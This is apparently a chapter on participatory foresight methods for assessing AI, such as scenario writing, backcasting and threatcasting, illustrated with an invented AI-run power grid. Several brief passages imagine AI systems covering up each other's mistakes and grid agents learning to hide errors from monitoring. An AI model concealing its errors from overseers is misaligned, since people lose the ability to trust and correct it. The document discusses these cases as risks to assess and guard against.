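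The assessor first decides whose stories to collect. Kieslich and his co-authors want a broad group that includes developers, people who would use the technology at work, and ordinary users, including people from marginalised groups. Participants read about what the technology can do, where it falls short and how it is developing, and learn what makes a good story. Each then writes a story alone, in an online survey or a workshop. Afterwards they reflect on it, for example by explaining which of their values shaped it, suggesting how to prevent a harm, or judging whether a proposed law would help. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) varies the method by having a language model rewrite stories as if a law were already in force.

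The researchers then code the texts by attaching short labels to passages (open coding) and grouping related labels into broader categories (axial coding). If a participant wrote about an engineer who has forgotten how to balance the grid, a researcher might label the passage "loss of skills" and group it with other harms to individuals. The researchers can then count how many stories mention each impact and compare groups of writers. They also keep quotations, because counts leave out the circumstances that made the impact matter.

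Kieslich and colleagues admit that the method can be expensive, that some groups may be unable or unwilling to take part, and that any bias in the instructions will affect the stories. This bias also makes the method less society-centred than it looks. Participants write about their own lives, but only after reading about a technology, so they are unlikely to describe a future in which it plays no part.

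### Stories about chatbots and legal disputes

For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos recruited 135 people in the United States through Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies. Each participant had to write a story of about 300 words about how personal chatbots could affect users or society. The story had to be set five years ahead in the society where the participant lived. The briefing included a screenshot of ChatGPT and listed what chatbots can do and four limitations: inaccuracy, privacy and security problems, bias, and a poor grasp of context. After finishing the story, participants explained why its impacts mattered to them and how these related to their idea of a good society.

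The researchers removed 15 stories that weren't about personal chatbots. They also contacted 16 writers whose texts a detection program had flagged as probably written by AI, and 14 of them withdrew. That left 106 stories, some of which described more than one kind of impact.

| | Desirable impacts | Undesirable impacts |
|---|---|---|
| **On individuals** | 47 stories (44.3%), for example encouragement, faster learning and easier work | 40 stories (37.7%), for example lost skills, isolation and over-reliance |
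| **On society** | 5 stories (4.7%), for example communities working together and better understanding between cultures | 26 stories (24.5%), for example unemployment, misinformation and power in the hands of a few companies |

Undesirable effects on society appeared five times as often as desirable ones. A story follows particular characters, so the format may favour effects on individuals, but that doesn't explain this imbalance. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people expect chatbots to be useful to them personally but worry about what widespread use will do to society. Assessors who want to hear about desirable futures for society may therefore have to ask for them directly.

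Some undesirable impacts, such as inaccurate answers and privacy violations, closely match the limitations in the briefing, and participants may have taken them from there. The briefing did not mention the loss of creativity, the decline of human contact or the abandonment of religion, so these are better evidence of participants' own concerns. Most participants worried less about chatbots malfunctioning than about how people would use them and come to depend on them.

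The researchers also tested whether the writers' backgrounds predicted what they wrote. White participants described undesirable impacts more often than others (59 per cent against 44 per cent). This was the only statistically significant association among nine characteristics tested in each of two models, and neither model was significant as a whole, so it may well be due to chance. Kieslich and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The sample also left out people without the digital skills to join an online panel, who may be most affected when a service moves to a chatbot.

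A newer study, *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026), collected 100 stories about generative AI in legal disputes five years in the future. The writers were 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals each from the European Union and the United States. They took part in March and April 2025 and had to spend at least 25 minutes on their story. The researchers replaced 19 stories that the detection program had flagged and whose writers then withdrew.

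The stories covered every stage of a dispute, from asking a chatbot a first question to receiving a binding ruling from an AI judge. The researchers sorted the risks into five groups: errors and limitations of the AI, injustice and bias, problems of governance, economic and environmental harm, and damage to human relationships. An American legal professional wrote about software that translates and summarises a woman's account of what happened to her in her home country, and makes it sound less serious than it was. A European citizen imagined a tool, developed with help from large Portuguese law firms, that gave better strategies to clients with more money. The harm in these stories depends on the software, who supplied the data and who can afford a lawyer.

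A European legal professional imagined two AI systems that cover up each other's mistakes. Kieslich and colleagues discuss this story under governance, as an example of interdependence between tools. A researcher interested in loss of control might have labelled it deception and looked for other stories like it. An assessor therefore needs to know who wrote the texts, who coded them, and what the coders were looking for.

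In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) now recommend the method for assessing systemic risks from AI, as a complement to existing assessments.

### Present concerns and advanced AI

A critic could object that these participants describe today's worries in a slightly later setting and seldom consider advanced AI. Much in the chatbot study supports this objection. Unemployment and misinformation were already common topics of public debate, many of the benefits were things chatbots could already do, and none of the main categories of impact concerned AI systems that escape human control.

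The task partly explains this. Participants had to write a believable story set only five years ahead, about a digital assistant that answers questions, schedules appointments and sends messages. They had little reason to write about a system that makes long plans and acts on them alone. An assessor could give participants a later date and a briefing on more advanced AI, but it would then be hard to tell the participants' own fears from those in the briefing. Experts also struggle to look far ahead. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), who use simulated agents to work through a futures wheel, say that impact assessments often stress near-term risks because human judgement gets worse over longer periods.

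Kieslich and his co-authors would reply that they aren't trying to predict the future. Their *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes scenario writing as a way to imagine outcomes that can guide present action. The chatbot study adds that even an unrealistic scenario expresses real hopes and fears. This is a good answer if Parliament wants to know what people value, but a poor one if it wants to know what the agents might do, because people's sincere fears may not include the main danger.

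The objection is weaker for passive loss of control than for active loss of control. The passive form grows out of reliance and lost skills, which participants described without prompting from the briefing. They didn't need to understand how a chatbot works to notice that people might stop thinking for themselves. The active form depends on technical questions, such as whether an AI system could deceive the people monitoring it. The story about the two legal systems shows that someone outside AI research can imagine this, but one story in 100 is a weak basis for identifying such dangers, so an assessor would also need technical experts.

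### When moral standards change

Participants in these studies judge the future by their current values, which may change. In 2010, Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding addressed this problem by proposing techno-moral scenarios, in which moral standards develop along with the technology. They thought existing methods concentrated on "hard" impacts, such as measurable effects on health and safety, and neglected "soft" ones, such as changes in responsibilities, norms and identities.

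The assessor first describes present moral practice, including how its rules came about and where people already disagree. Next, the assessor introduces the technology and works out the arguments it would provoke, drawing on the kinds of argument that recur in debates about new technologies. The assessor then judges how the controversy might plausibly end, and that outcome becomes the starting point for the next round. Boenink and her colleagues demonstrated the method with a scenario about nanotechnology in medicine and the rules for experiments on humans.

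On the invented grid, most people might at first insist that an engineer approve every decision to cut off a district. The agents then prove faster, and shortages affect fewer homes. One evening an engineer overrules them and prolongs a blackout. Affected families sue the operator, and a court finds the engineer negligent. Ten years later, people might regard human intervention as reckless. Someone today could see this as a country that has given up control, while its citizens wonder why people ever left such decisions to tired engineers working at night.

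A claim that a future is desirable must therefore specify to whom, by what values and at what date. Counting only later opinions would allow a technology to be justified by changes it had caused in people's standards, while counting only present opinions would impose today's standards on everyone who came later. An assessor can report both judgements and ask how the standards changed. Approval of the agents means more if people could have refused them and chose to keep them than if nobody could run the grid without them any more. This matters especially for the passive form of loss of control, because people who can't go back have a strong reason to accept their situation.

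Techno-moral scenarios are at least as speculative as technical ones, because moral change doesn't follow a trend that an assessor can extrapolate. They are most useful for finding values that people take for granted and might lose without noticing.

### The grid from both starting points

Suppose the assessors hold two workshops on the invented grid. In one, participants study the agents' design and look for consequences. In the other, they talk about their work, their homes and their experience of power cuts before anyone mentions the agents.

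| | Starting from the agents | Starting from the people |
|---|---|---|
| **Desirable future** | The agents see a shortage coming two days ahead, and the steelworks has time to change its shifts. | Patients who depend on electrical equipment get a battery and a warning before any cut. |
| **Undesirable future** | A faulty sensor leads the agents to disconnect far more customers than necessary. | After several cuts that nobody can explain, poorer districts stop believing the operator's warnings. |
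| **Route to loss of control** | The agents learn to hide errors from the monitoring system. | The operator doesn't replace retiring engineers, and the country forgets how to run the grid by hand. |
| **Condition that Parliament could set** | Separate sensors that the agents cannot alter | A minimum crew that regularly practises manual balancing |
| **Likely to be missed** | Usees, and the uses that people discover for themselves | Faults that only a specialist would know about |

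The two lists could overlap. The futures wheel also led from the agents to the loss of trained engineers, but only after several steps, while an engineer in the second workshop might mention it in the first five minutes. The remedies differ more. Participants who start from the agents tend to look for changes to the agents. The patient's battery would help in a power cut from any cause, and Parliament could pay for it even if it rejected the plan.

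An invented comparison can't show how real participants would respond. The chatbot and legal studies can't either, because everyone in them read about the technology before writing. A proper test would ask the same people both questions, with half starting from the technology and half from society, since the first answer is likely to influence the second. Assessors with time for only one workshop should ask about people's lives first and describe the agents afterwards, because participants can't forget a briefing once they have heard it.

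## Eliciting desirable futures

The writers in the chatbot study seldom described desirable futures for society. An assessor can ask for such futures directly, but then has to turn the answers into something a parliament can act on. Backcasting, which works backwards from a desired future, is a way to do both.

### Backcasting

John Robinson of the University of Waterloo coined the term "backcasting" in a 1982 article on energy policy. He wanted to know how people could reach a desirable energy future, whether or not it was the likely one. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed using the method to study changes 20 to 100 years ahead, particularly in national problems of environment and development. Forecasts that only extend present trends are weak over such long periods because people can decide to change course.

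In outline, the participants in a backcast:

1. choose a date and an end state, and set the criteria by which they would recognise it;
2. describe the end state in enough detail for other people to question it;
3. work back towards the present, asking at each stage what must already have changed;
4. test whether the path is physically, technically, economically and politically possible;
5. derive the steps that someone has to take now.

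The order of the steps varies. MarineSpecies Traits Wiki's *Backcasting*, a short guide to the method, puts the feasibility test before working backwards from the end state. The order makes little difference, because a group whose path fails the test has to go back and change either the path or the end state.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises people to explore the range of possible futures in a separate exercise before describing the future they want. Otherwise, they may just describe a continuation of today's arrangements.

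### A backcast for the grid

In the grid illustration, suppose the assessment office invites engineers, steelworkers, residents of the rural district and patients who use medical equipment at home to describe the electricity supply they want in 2050. They settle on four criteria: the country runs on renewable power, no blackout lasts longer than six hours, no patient loses power without a warning and a charged battery, and a human crew can take over from any automatic system within half an hour.

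The group then describes a windless evening in January 2050. The steelworks moved its shifts two days ago, the patients' batteries are full, and the crew is halfway through its monthly drill with the automatic systems switched off. The participants work backwards to find out what this crew depends on.

| Year | What has to be true | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | A crew can balance the grid by hand. | This is one of the criteria. |
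| 2041 | The last engineers who did this work every day have trained their successors. | They retire this year. |
| 2036 | The operator has hired those successors. | They need five years beside an experienced engineer. |
| 2027 | Parliament has made a minimum crew a condition of approval. | Once the agents work well, the operator will save money by not hiring. |

If the assessors had worked forwards from today, they might have treated the retirements as a problem for 2041. The backcast gives them a deadline five years earlier and a reason to act before the agents start work. This is probably the backcast's most useful result for the passive form of loss of control, in which each missed deadline is easy to overlook.

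The feasibility test could be less encouraging. Suppose the country uses 20 gigawatts on average, and sunshine, rivers and imports supply 12 of them in a windless week. The missing 8 gigawatts add up to 1,344 gigawatt-hours over seven days. If the country's batteries hold 100 gigawatt-hours in total, they will be empty after 12.5 hours. The group would have to plan for another kind of storage, accept large cuts in consumption, or give up a criterion.

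None of the four criteria mentions AI. The agents might help to meet them, but participants can now ask whether a conventional program would do as well. In *Backcasting*, a set of lecture slides from Delft, Mulder (2010) tells students to begin with needs rather than technology. Used this way, backcasting is society-centred. Researchers who have applied it to AI have usually had to put AI into the end state because they wanted to study AI.

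### The Corvinus study

Köves, Feher and colleagues (*Entangled AI*, 2024) ran a backcast in Hungary in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They had searched the leading journals and found no earlier backcast on the future of AI in general. Their panel consisted of 16 people who all dealt with AI or technology in their work. They included developers from the energy and car industries, university researchers, a lawyer, a journalist and the head of a non-profit organisation.

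The panel met for two one-day workshops. It spent an hour brainstorming and five hours developing an ideal vision, using the World Café format, in which people move between small groups. The researchers merged the results into a single text, which the participants reviewed and revised. For another four hours, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025. They did this with a modified futures wheel, so people can also use the tool to reason backwards from a goal.

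Afterwards the researchers spent ten hours turning the participants' arguments into a causal map. They also coined the name "entangled AI" for the future the participants had described, in which AI, people, society and nature depend on each other so closely that AI has to serve all of them. The name comes from quantum physics, where entangled particles remain connected at a distance.

On the map, ten factors lead directly to individual well-being, which the participants seem to have treated as the purpose of the whole system. They also wanted AI to support ecological sustainability, social justice and resilience, and they wanted people to be free not to use it. They distrusted centralised AI because it would make everyone dependent on the same system.

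Some factors have arrows leading out of them but none leading in. Köves and colleagues call these preconditions and compare them to credos. The preconditions include open knowledge of how AI works, a say for citizens in collective decisions, and continued human oversight of the direction in which AI develops. The participants assumed that AI would by then be fully capable of developing itself, but that humans would still oversee it, for example through communities of experts.

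That assumption is the hardest part of the vision for anyone worried about loss of control. If a factor has no incoming arrows, nothing on the map brings it about. A backcast should continue from there and specify who would oversee a self-developing AI, what powers they would need and by when. The article describes the vision in much more detail than the steps towards it, which makes it less useful to a legislator.

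The participants remarked at the end that they had hardly discussed technology itself and had talked instead about how society, the economy and ethics fit together. This is striking because most of them were technical people, and researchers in human–computer interaction tend to write about the future in terms of technology. However, the organisers had set the themes in advance and may have steered the discussion. Köves and colleagues also credit backcasting with helping the group avoid pessimism, but they had asked the group for an ideal future, so the lack of pessimism mainly shows that people followed the instructions.

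### Adding history

Two years later, a different group tried to fix what it saw as a weakness of the method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

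RAND had used backcasting before, for example with people who already shared the goal of ending all traffic deaths in the United States. There was no shared goal for AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers supplied two futures set in 2045. In *Rising Choir*, each person has two humanoid robots on average, the world economy is twenty times larger, and an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly. In *The Singularis*, people with AI enhancements live peacefully beside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

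Two groups each took one future and spent an hour explaining how the world had got there. Participants imagined that they had written a bestseller on the subject in 2045, and a journalist then interviewed them about it. The *Singularis* group proposed a fairly concrete path in which patients with chronic illnesses demand AI implants, regulators approve the implants as treatments, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. The *Rising Choir* group spent much of its hour disputing the scenario. Its members doubted, for instance, that a tool built on public opinion would give enough weight to expert knowledge.

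The organisers had expected backcasting alone to fall short because AI could change society so much that people would struggle to imagine the result. They thought history could let participants check their speculation against past events and remind them how different the past was from the present, which makes a very different future easier to believe in. Over lunch they presented three cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries, covering machines that replaced workers, the slow and unstable growth that followed technologies such as electricity, and the rise of industrial monopolies.

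In the afternoon, the groups revised their paths. The *Rising Choir* group discussed which 20th-century institutions would need rebuilding and how people have sometimes managed complicated shared affairs without a state in charge. The *Singularis* group discussed regulation and how few AI experts governments employ. In the closing session, participants worried about AI monopolies and called for more flexible regulation and more international cooperation.

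Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases broadened the discussion. They may be right, but the discussion could also have broadened because the afternoon was the participants' second attempt at the task and they had already heard the other group's report. The organisers did not formally evaluate the effect. They suggest surveying participants before and after, and running parallel workshops in which some groups are not given the historical cases.

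Historical cases can also narrow participants' imagination. After hearing the cases, the *Rising Choir* group concluded that AI would be less transformative than some people expect. That may be correct, but it isn't obviously a bolder view of the future. None of the three cases involved a technology that could act against its operators, so they are a better guide to monopoly and unemployment than to the active form of loss of control. The organisers had already set that aside by asking participants to focus on flourishing rather than existential risk.

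### Futures workshops

At RAND, participants started criticising the desirable future as soon as they saw it. Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer, and his collaborator Norbert Müllert had earlier developed the futures workshop to involve citizens in plans that experts and officials would otherwise make for them. The workshop has three main phases, one of which is reserved for criticism.

In the critique phase, participants list everything that bothers them about the present situation and group the complaints into themes. In the imagination phase, they turn the complaints into wishes and develop these as if money, law and power were no obstacle. Nobody may object that an idea is unrealistic. Participants can raise these objections in the implementation phase, when they ask which parts of their ideas they could achieve, who would resist, and what they could do first.

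Suppose residents of the rural district hold such a workshop. Someone complains that the grid operator tells them about its plans only after it has made them. In the imagination phase, the residents turn this complaint into a vision of a district that owns its power supply and sells the surplus to the operator. In the implementation phase, they find they cannot afford the whole scheme but could ask for a shared battery and a vote on where the operator puts it.

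Unlike backcasting, which begins with a goal, the futures workshop begins with participants' complaints. This suits people who have never thought about what they want from an electricity grid but remember what annoyed them about it. The drawback is that wishes formed by reversing complaints tend to be limited to problems people have already experienced. The residents have no complaints yet about AI agents that hide errors, so they are unlikely to wish for agents that don't hide them.

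In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew on this tradition for a workshop about open AI. Developers call an AI model open when they release some of its parts for others to use, such as the code, the training data or the numbers the model has learned. Seventy-five people registered, just over half of them from universities, a fifth from civil society, and smaller numbers from industry, government and foundations.

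The first day consisted of talks and panel discussions, so there was no critique phase of the kind Jungk and Müllert described. On the second day, groups of seven to nine people described the world they wanted to live in ten years later and what part AI might play in it. The groups then proposed actions and finally listed research questions. Their visions had much in common, including shared prosperity, democratic control of AI, personal control over data and respect for the environment. Agreement was harder to maintain when they discussed actions.

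### Why good futures are harder to write

SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026) describes a workshop that this Berlin research cluster held with a science-fiction bookshop in May 2026. Seventeen people split into three groups to write a dystopia, a utopia and an ambivalent scenario about AI in 2036. They had two and a half hours, and the scenarios had to be plausible and concrete.

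The dystopia opened in a robot doctor's waiting room and made the audience laugh. In the ambivalent scenario, children at one school learned with a public AI while richer parents elsewhere paid for a better one. The utopia gave every pupil an AI learning companion, which left teachers free for ethics, debate and mental health. Its writers felt they first had to break up monopolies, share out technology companies' profits and introduce a basic income.

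The organisers thought the utopia was perhaps the hardest of the three to construct. Dystopias can extend existing problems and lend themselves to drama, but writers of a utopia have to promise something without sounding naive or dull. Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who coached at the workshop, added that people imagining a utopia quickly slip into imagining a hidden authoritarian system.

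These results come from one afternoon, as described by its organisers, and the three groups had different members, but they fit other evidence. RAND's organisers had to supply ready-made desirable futures, and the participants still found flaws in them. Desirable futures are also harder to write convincingly because more has to go right. A convincing blackout scenario needs one fault that spreads, while a scenario of good electricity supply has to make storage, prices, skills and fairness all work at once, and readers who disagree about fairness will not all accept the result as good. Deliberately dystopian methods make use of this asymmetry.

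Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination has produced science fiction about technology since 2012. *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment* (Eschrich, Finn and Wylie, 2026) describes its method. Small teams of authors, artists, engineers, social scientists and other specialists usually start with a workshop, and their stories, pictures and essays appear as free books. The paper discusses books about space travel, solar power and nuclear waste, not AI, but the approach would transfer easily.

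These stories avoid dullness because people in a desirable future still want different things. In Andrew Dana Hudson's "Under the Grid", Detroit has built a scaffold for solar panels above the city, and property owners must generate power in the space over their land. Ingrid helps to run the system. Her chronically ill mother faces eviction because she has used her space to shelter migrating birds. The two campaign to change the rules and lose the vote. The reader sees a future with clean power, but also who loses out and which local body decides.

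In another story, by Deji Bryce Olukotun, a petrochemical engineer from Guyana who has spent decades in Texas working to fit in feels threatened by the prospect of moving to a solar-powered community. A survey might record him as an opponent of solar power, but the story shows that his reasons have more to do with belonging than with energy. An assessor could apply this to the grid by asking what the night-shift engineers would lose in the best version of the plan, even if their wages stayed the same.

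The center also publishes several futures together. For *Cities of Light*, four teams each imagined a different American city running on solar power. In the Chicago story, people store food in older ways and slow down energy-intensive work in winter. This is one way to deal with the shortage of stored power in the grid backcast. The backcast's participants might not have thought of it, because they took current consumption habits for granted.

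Eschrich and colleagues say they have not measured the effect of the stories on readers or on policy. A good writer can also make an unworkable future attractive. Involving engineers reduces that risk, but a story about the grid would still need a calculation of whether supply could meet demand during a week without wind.

### Whose wishes count

The participants in these exercises do not represent the population of any country. All 16 members of the Hungarian panel were White, and 15 were men. Most of RAND's participants already had ties to one of the organisers, often as advisory board members. The openness workshop's participants were mostly based in the United States. Eschrich and colleagues acknowledge that their contributors tend to be richer than average and to come from high-status institutions.

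Who takes part affects which futures a group wishes for. Participants at RAND objected to the ten-hour working week because some people find satisfaction and status in their work. That is true, but senior professionals are more likely to raise it than warehouse workers. The Hungarian panel's enthusiasm for open-source AI may likewise be partly due to a member who promotes open-source knowledge.

Inviting a wider range of groups would help, and each group could also prepare its own backcast. Lempert and colleagues point out that people who disagree about the ideal future may still find near-term policies compatible with many such futures. In the grid example, steelworkers who want predictable shifts and patients who want time to charge a battery might both propose a law requiring two days' notice of planned power cuts. Parliament could pass that law without choosing between the groups' visions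 of 2050.

The steps that everyone agrees on don't remove the conflict. In a severe shortage, the operator can keep power on in one district only by taking it from another, and every early measure favors some districts over others. If the assessors report only the agreed steps, they will leave out the decision about which districts lose power first, which matters most to the people who live there.

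### Agreement that hides conflict

Organisers disagree about whether participants should reach a common vision. Mulder's slides list building consensus as one of the tasks of backcasting, and a clear common goal does help people coordinate. Smith and her colleagues write that they initially expected the visions to converge, but they deliberately avoided seeking consensus because doing so can silence minorities.

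Participants broadly agreed that openness in AI was desirable, but the actions they listed showed how much they still disagreed. One group wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and also that systems should be "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Other proposals included legal protection for developers who release open models and liability for developers whose systems cause foreseeable harm.

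Smith and colleagues found four such tensions, mostly by comparing proposals that could not easily coexist. Participants had rarely argued openly about these tensions. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped run the workshop, and another analyst might have sorted the notes differently, but the contradictory proposals are in the written record. It seems that people can leave a visioning session believing they agree because nobody has asked them to choose between conflicting proposals.

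The Hungarian procedure is more prone to this problem. Its researchers merged many fragments into one vision, and although participants could correct the text, someone whose view had been left out would have had to argue for restoring it. An assessor can reduce the risk by testing each shared goal against a case that requires a trade-off. For example, everyone on the grid panel may want "fair" power cuts. Asking them whether the steelworks or a residential district should lose power first would show them whether they mean the same thing. The assessor should record their answers even if they never converge.

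### When AI changes what people want

A backcast for 2060 sets a goal on behalf of people who will have spent much of their lives with AI and may want something else. Techno-moral scenarios deal with changing standards by following them forwards in time, but a backcast requires a fixed goal to work back from.

One response is to make the goal less specific. In a framework associated with the Swedish scientist Karl-Henrik Robèrt, planners backcast from principles that any acceptable future must satisfy, without describing one future in detail. The Hungarian vision similarly calls for human autonomy and warns against psychologically harmful dependence on digital systems. Such principles protect later generations' ability to choose, but they still reflect today's values and give less guidance than a specific goal. For example, a grid operator who adopts the principle "keep people able to run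 the grid" still has to work out how many engineers to hire.

Köves and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise regularly, which lets people revise the goal as they learn. This would be enough for most technologies, but it could fail for AI because the systems being assessed may have influenced what the people assessing them want. If citizens get most of their information about the grid from AI assistants, and in 2040 they drop the demand for a human crew, a new workshop will record the change but won't show whether they had good reasons for it.

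The assessors could therefore record why participants chose each criterion. Some might want the crew in case the agents fail, and a later parliament could then replace it with a better safeguard. Others might want it because they believe people should govern the systems they depend on, so a better safeguard would not satisfy them. With the reasons on record, a parliament that abolished the crew in 2040 would at least know which of the two it was setting aside.

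## Eliciting undesirable futures

Developers who have spent two years on the agents for the invented grid are unlikely to volunteer ways the agents could ruin someone's life. *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) gives some psychological reasons. People defend their own ideas to protect their self-worth. They look for information that confirms what they already believe, and members of a team reinforce each other's opinions. Some also keep quiet because they don't want to seem too pessimistic. An assessor who simply asks what could go wrong may therefore get a short list of harms that everyone already knew about.

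### Forty methods

Diefenbach et al. searched for methods for foreseeing the harmful ethical or social consequences of a technology. They selected 40 methods from about 150 sources, sorted them into five clusters, and recorded whether each one covers both good and bad outcomes or concentrates on problems.

| Cluster | How the methods work | Good and bad outcomes | Mainly problems |
|---|---|---|---|
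| Technology assessment | Experts, sometimes with stakeholders, study a technology's wider effects. | 3 | 6 |
| Speculative and critical design | People invent stories, objects or staged situations to provoke discussion. | 10 | 9 |
| Scenario planning | People explore possible futures so that decision-makers can prepare for them. | 2 | 5 |
| Crowdsourced prediction | Organisers combine many people's judgements about one outcome. | 2 | 0 |
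| Combined frameworks | Assessors use several foresight methods together. | 0 | 3 |
| **All methods** | | **17** | **23** |

Most of the methods concentrate on problems, which is unsurprising because the researchers were looking for methods that could reveal harm. Even so, 17 of them, including the futures wheel, also look for benefits. Four of the 23 problem-focused methods deliberately push participants towards dystopia or catastrophe: threatcasting, Black Mirror brainstorming, and two methods that draw on literature (pastiche scenarios and the poetics of design fiction).

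Diefenbach and colleagues think a dystopian focus may work better than a neutral one when the aim is prevention. Imagining a worst case could counteract optimism and make people feel they need to act, and an exercise that requires bad news also gives participants permission to raise problems. This is plausible, but the review compares descriptions of methods and includes no experiment testing whether people who look for dystopias find more harms than people who look for outcomes of every kind.

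### Negation and abstraction

All 40 methods include some protection against one-sided thinking, even if it is only a diverse choice of participants. The next most common protections are negation, used in 29 methods, and abstraction, used in 28, so at least 17 methods use both.

Negation means considering opposing perspectives. If the grid operator claims that its agents will share out a shortage fairly, participants have to argue that they won't. They might suggest that the agents will learn to cut off the districts that complain least. Participants can also take the view of an adversary, such as a trader who makes money whenever power runs short, and ask how that person would use the system. The weakness of negation is that it needs a claim to oppose, so participants won't think to question the effect on neighbouring countries if nobody has made a promise about it.

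Abstraction means leaving familiar ways of thinking behind and looking for a more general principle. An engineer might worry that the grid's agents and the steelworks' agents will react to each other. The more general worry is that automated systems will react to each other faster than people can follow. Someone may then remember 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, with automated trading programs among the causes. The group now has a reason to ask about sudden swings in electricity prices, but it also has to check where the comparison fails. For example, a grid operator can't suspend the demand for electricity the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for a few minutes.

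Diefenbach and colleagues also recommend some structure, so that participants don't spend the whole session on one kind of harm. Participants could go through social, technological, environmental, economic and political effects in turn, or they could consider the technology in general, then the particular product, then its uses. For the grid, these three levels would be learning agents, the operator's software, and the use of that software in a shortage.

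### Threatcasting

In threatcasting, participants imagine a threat about ten years ahead and then work out how to prevent it, limit the damage or recover. The futurist Brian David Johnson began using the method in 2011 while working at Intel. Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point later adopted it to study cyberattacks.

Organisers begin with inputs such as technical research, economic trends, cultural history and interviews with experts. Small groups discuss what these inputs could mean in combination, and each group writes a short story about a person doing something in a particular place. The group then works backwards from the story and lists actions, called gates, that people could take at different dates. It also lists flags, which are events outside its control that would show the threat in the story was getting closer. Organisers can later compare real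 events with the flags.

For the grid, one input could be the December 2015 attack in which hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A second input could come from an engineer who explains that home batteries report their charge over the internet and that the agents would rely on these reports.

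The group might then write about Ana, who is on night duty at a care home in the rural district in January 2036. Criminals have altered the readings from the district's batteries, so the agents calculate that every building has nine hours of stored electricity. The country is short of power, and the agents cut off this district first because that seems least harmful. The care home's battery lasts forty minutes. Ana phones the operator, and an engineer whose screen also shows nine hours tells her the battery must be faulty.

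| Year | Gate: what the country could do | Flag: what would show the threat getting closer |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | Give care homes and hospitals a telephone line to someone who can reverse a cut. | A neighbouring operator cuts off a district because of false data. |
| 2031 | Make the agents check battery readings against measurements from the power lines. | In a drill, batteries run out much sooner than their readings suggest. |
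| 2028 | Allow only batteries whose readings outsiders cannot easily alter. | Criminals start selling altered battery software. |

Ana's blackout requires false readings, agents that trust them, a rule that sacrifices the district with the most stored power, and an engineer who can't or won't reverse the decision. Removing any one of these would prevent this blackout, but the group risks preparing for the details of its own story while real attackers do something else. The telephone line is probably more valuable than tamper-resistant batteries, because it would help no matter what had misled the agents.

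Diefenbach and colleagues classify threatcasting as a dystopian method, although participants can also write about a future they want and plan how to encourage it. The researchers rate it as requiring a lot of time and expertise, so few assessors could run it every time a design changes.

### Black Mirror brainstorming

Black Mirror brainstorming is much cheaper. It takes its name from the British television series created by Charlie Brooker, in which new technologies often ruin people's lives while doing more or less what they were built to do. Diefenbach and colleagues list its requirements as a diverse group, some time and an interview guide, and its intended users as software developers, designers and their managers. Organisers run it in different ways, but a session could go as follows:

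1. The group describes the product and agrees on what it does when it works properly.
2. Participants assume that almost everyone uses it, and choose a character who wants something from it.
3. Small groups pitch an episode in which the character gets what they wanted and someone pays for it.
4. The other participants look for the point at which a different design or rule would have changed the ending.
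5. The developers turn these points into changes to the product, or into questions for further study.

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder uses a classroom version, the Black Mirror Writers Room, to teach technology ethics.

The most useful part is the assumption that the product works and that everyone has it. Ana's story needed criminals, but a pitch about the same grid could begin with agents that balance supply perfectly because households accept small cuts in their heating, and an app that shows who refused. One January, a street turns against an old man who kept his heating on, which no engineer would report as a fault.

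The format also favours futures that fit a television episode, with a character, a twist and an ending, preferably within an hour. It is poorly suited to gradual changes, such as the slow disappearance of engineers who can run a grid by hand. Participants who know the series may also just retell their favourite episode.

Diefenbach and colleagues suggest using harsher settings from fiction or history, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or the European witch hunts. These settings are extreme, but they limit speculation because participants know roughly how those societies work. In Orwell's world, for example, the grid agents would soon reward loyal districts with electricity. The researchers have also sketched their own method, named after Cassandra, the prophet nobody believed. Participants use cards to find harmful effects at different levels, then rate the severity and probability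 of each effect and plot them on a coloured diagram.

### Benefits and risks in the same survey

An assessor can also ask the same experts about good and bad outcomes and have them score both. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did this with its Expert Group on AI Futures, whose 54 members came from at least 21 countries and from government, business, universities and civil society (OECD, 2023).

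Staff compiled a list of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions from research, earlier events and the experts' own suggestions. Risks therefore outnumbered benefits by about two to one before scoring began. According to the OECD's (2024) summary of the group's second meeting, the experts gave each of the 131 items two scores from 0 to 10. They scored importance, meaning how much governments should focus on the item, and actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. Staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

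They then built a table of desirable and undesirable futures from items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. The undesirable futures included a race to the bottom on safety, frequent misuse of AI and harmful concentrations of power. Five of the six desirable futures were nearly the opposites of undesirable ones, such as strong technical safety tools instead of a lack of them. None of the six described a cured disease or a shorter working week. Covering benefits and risks in the same survey evidently doesn't guarantee a picture of a good future that is independent of the risks.

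The importance score combined the size of an impact with its probability, so a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance could receive the same score. The actionability filter is more worrying for the study of loss of control, because it removes dangers that experts consider important but don't know how to prevent. The filter makes sense for choosing next year's policies, but it is a poor way to decide which futures to fear.

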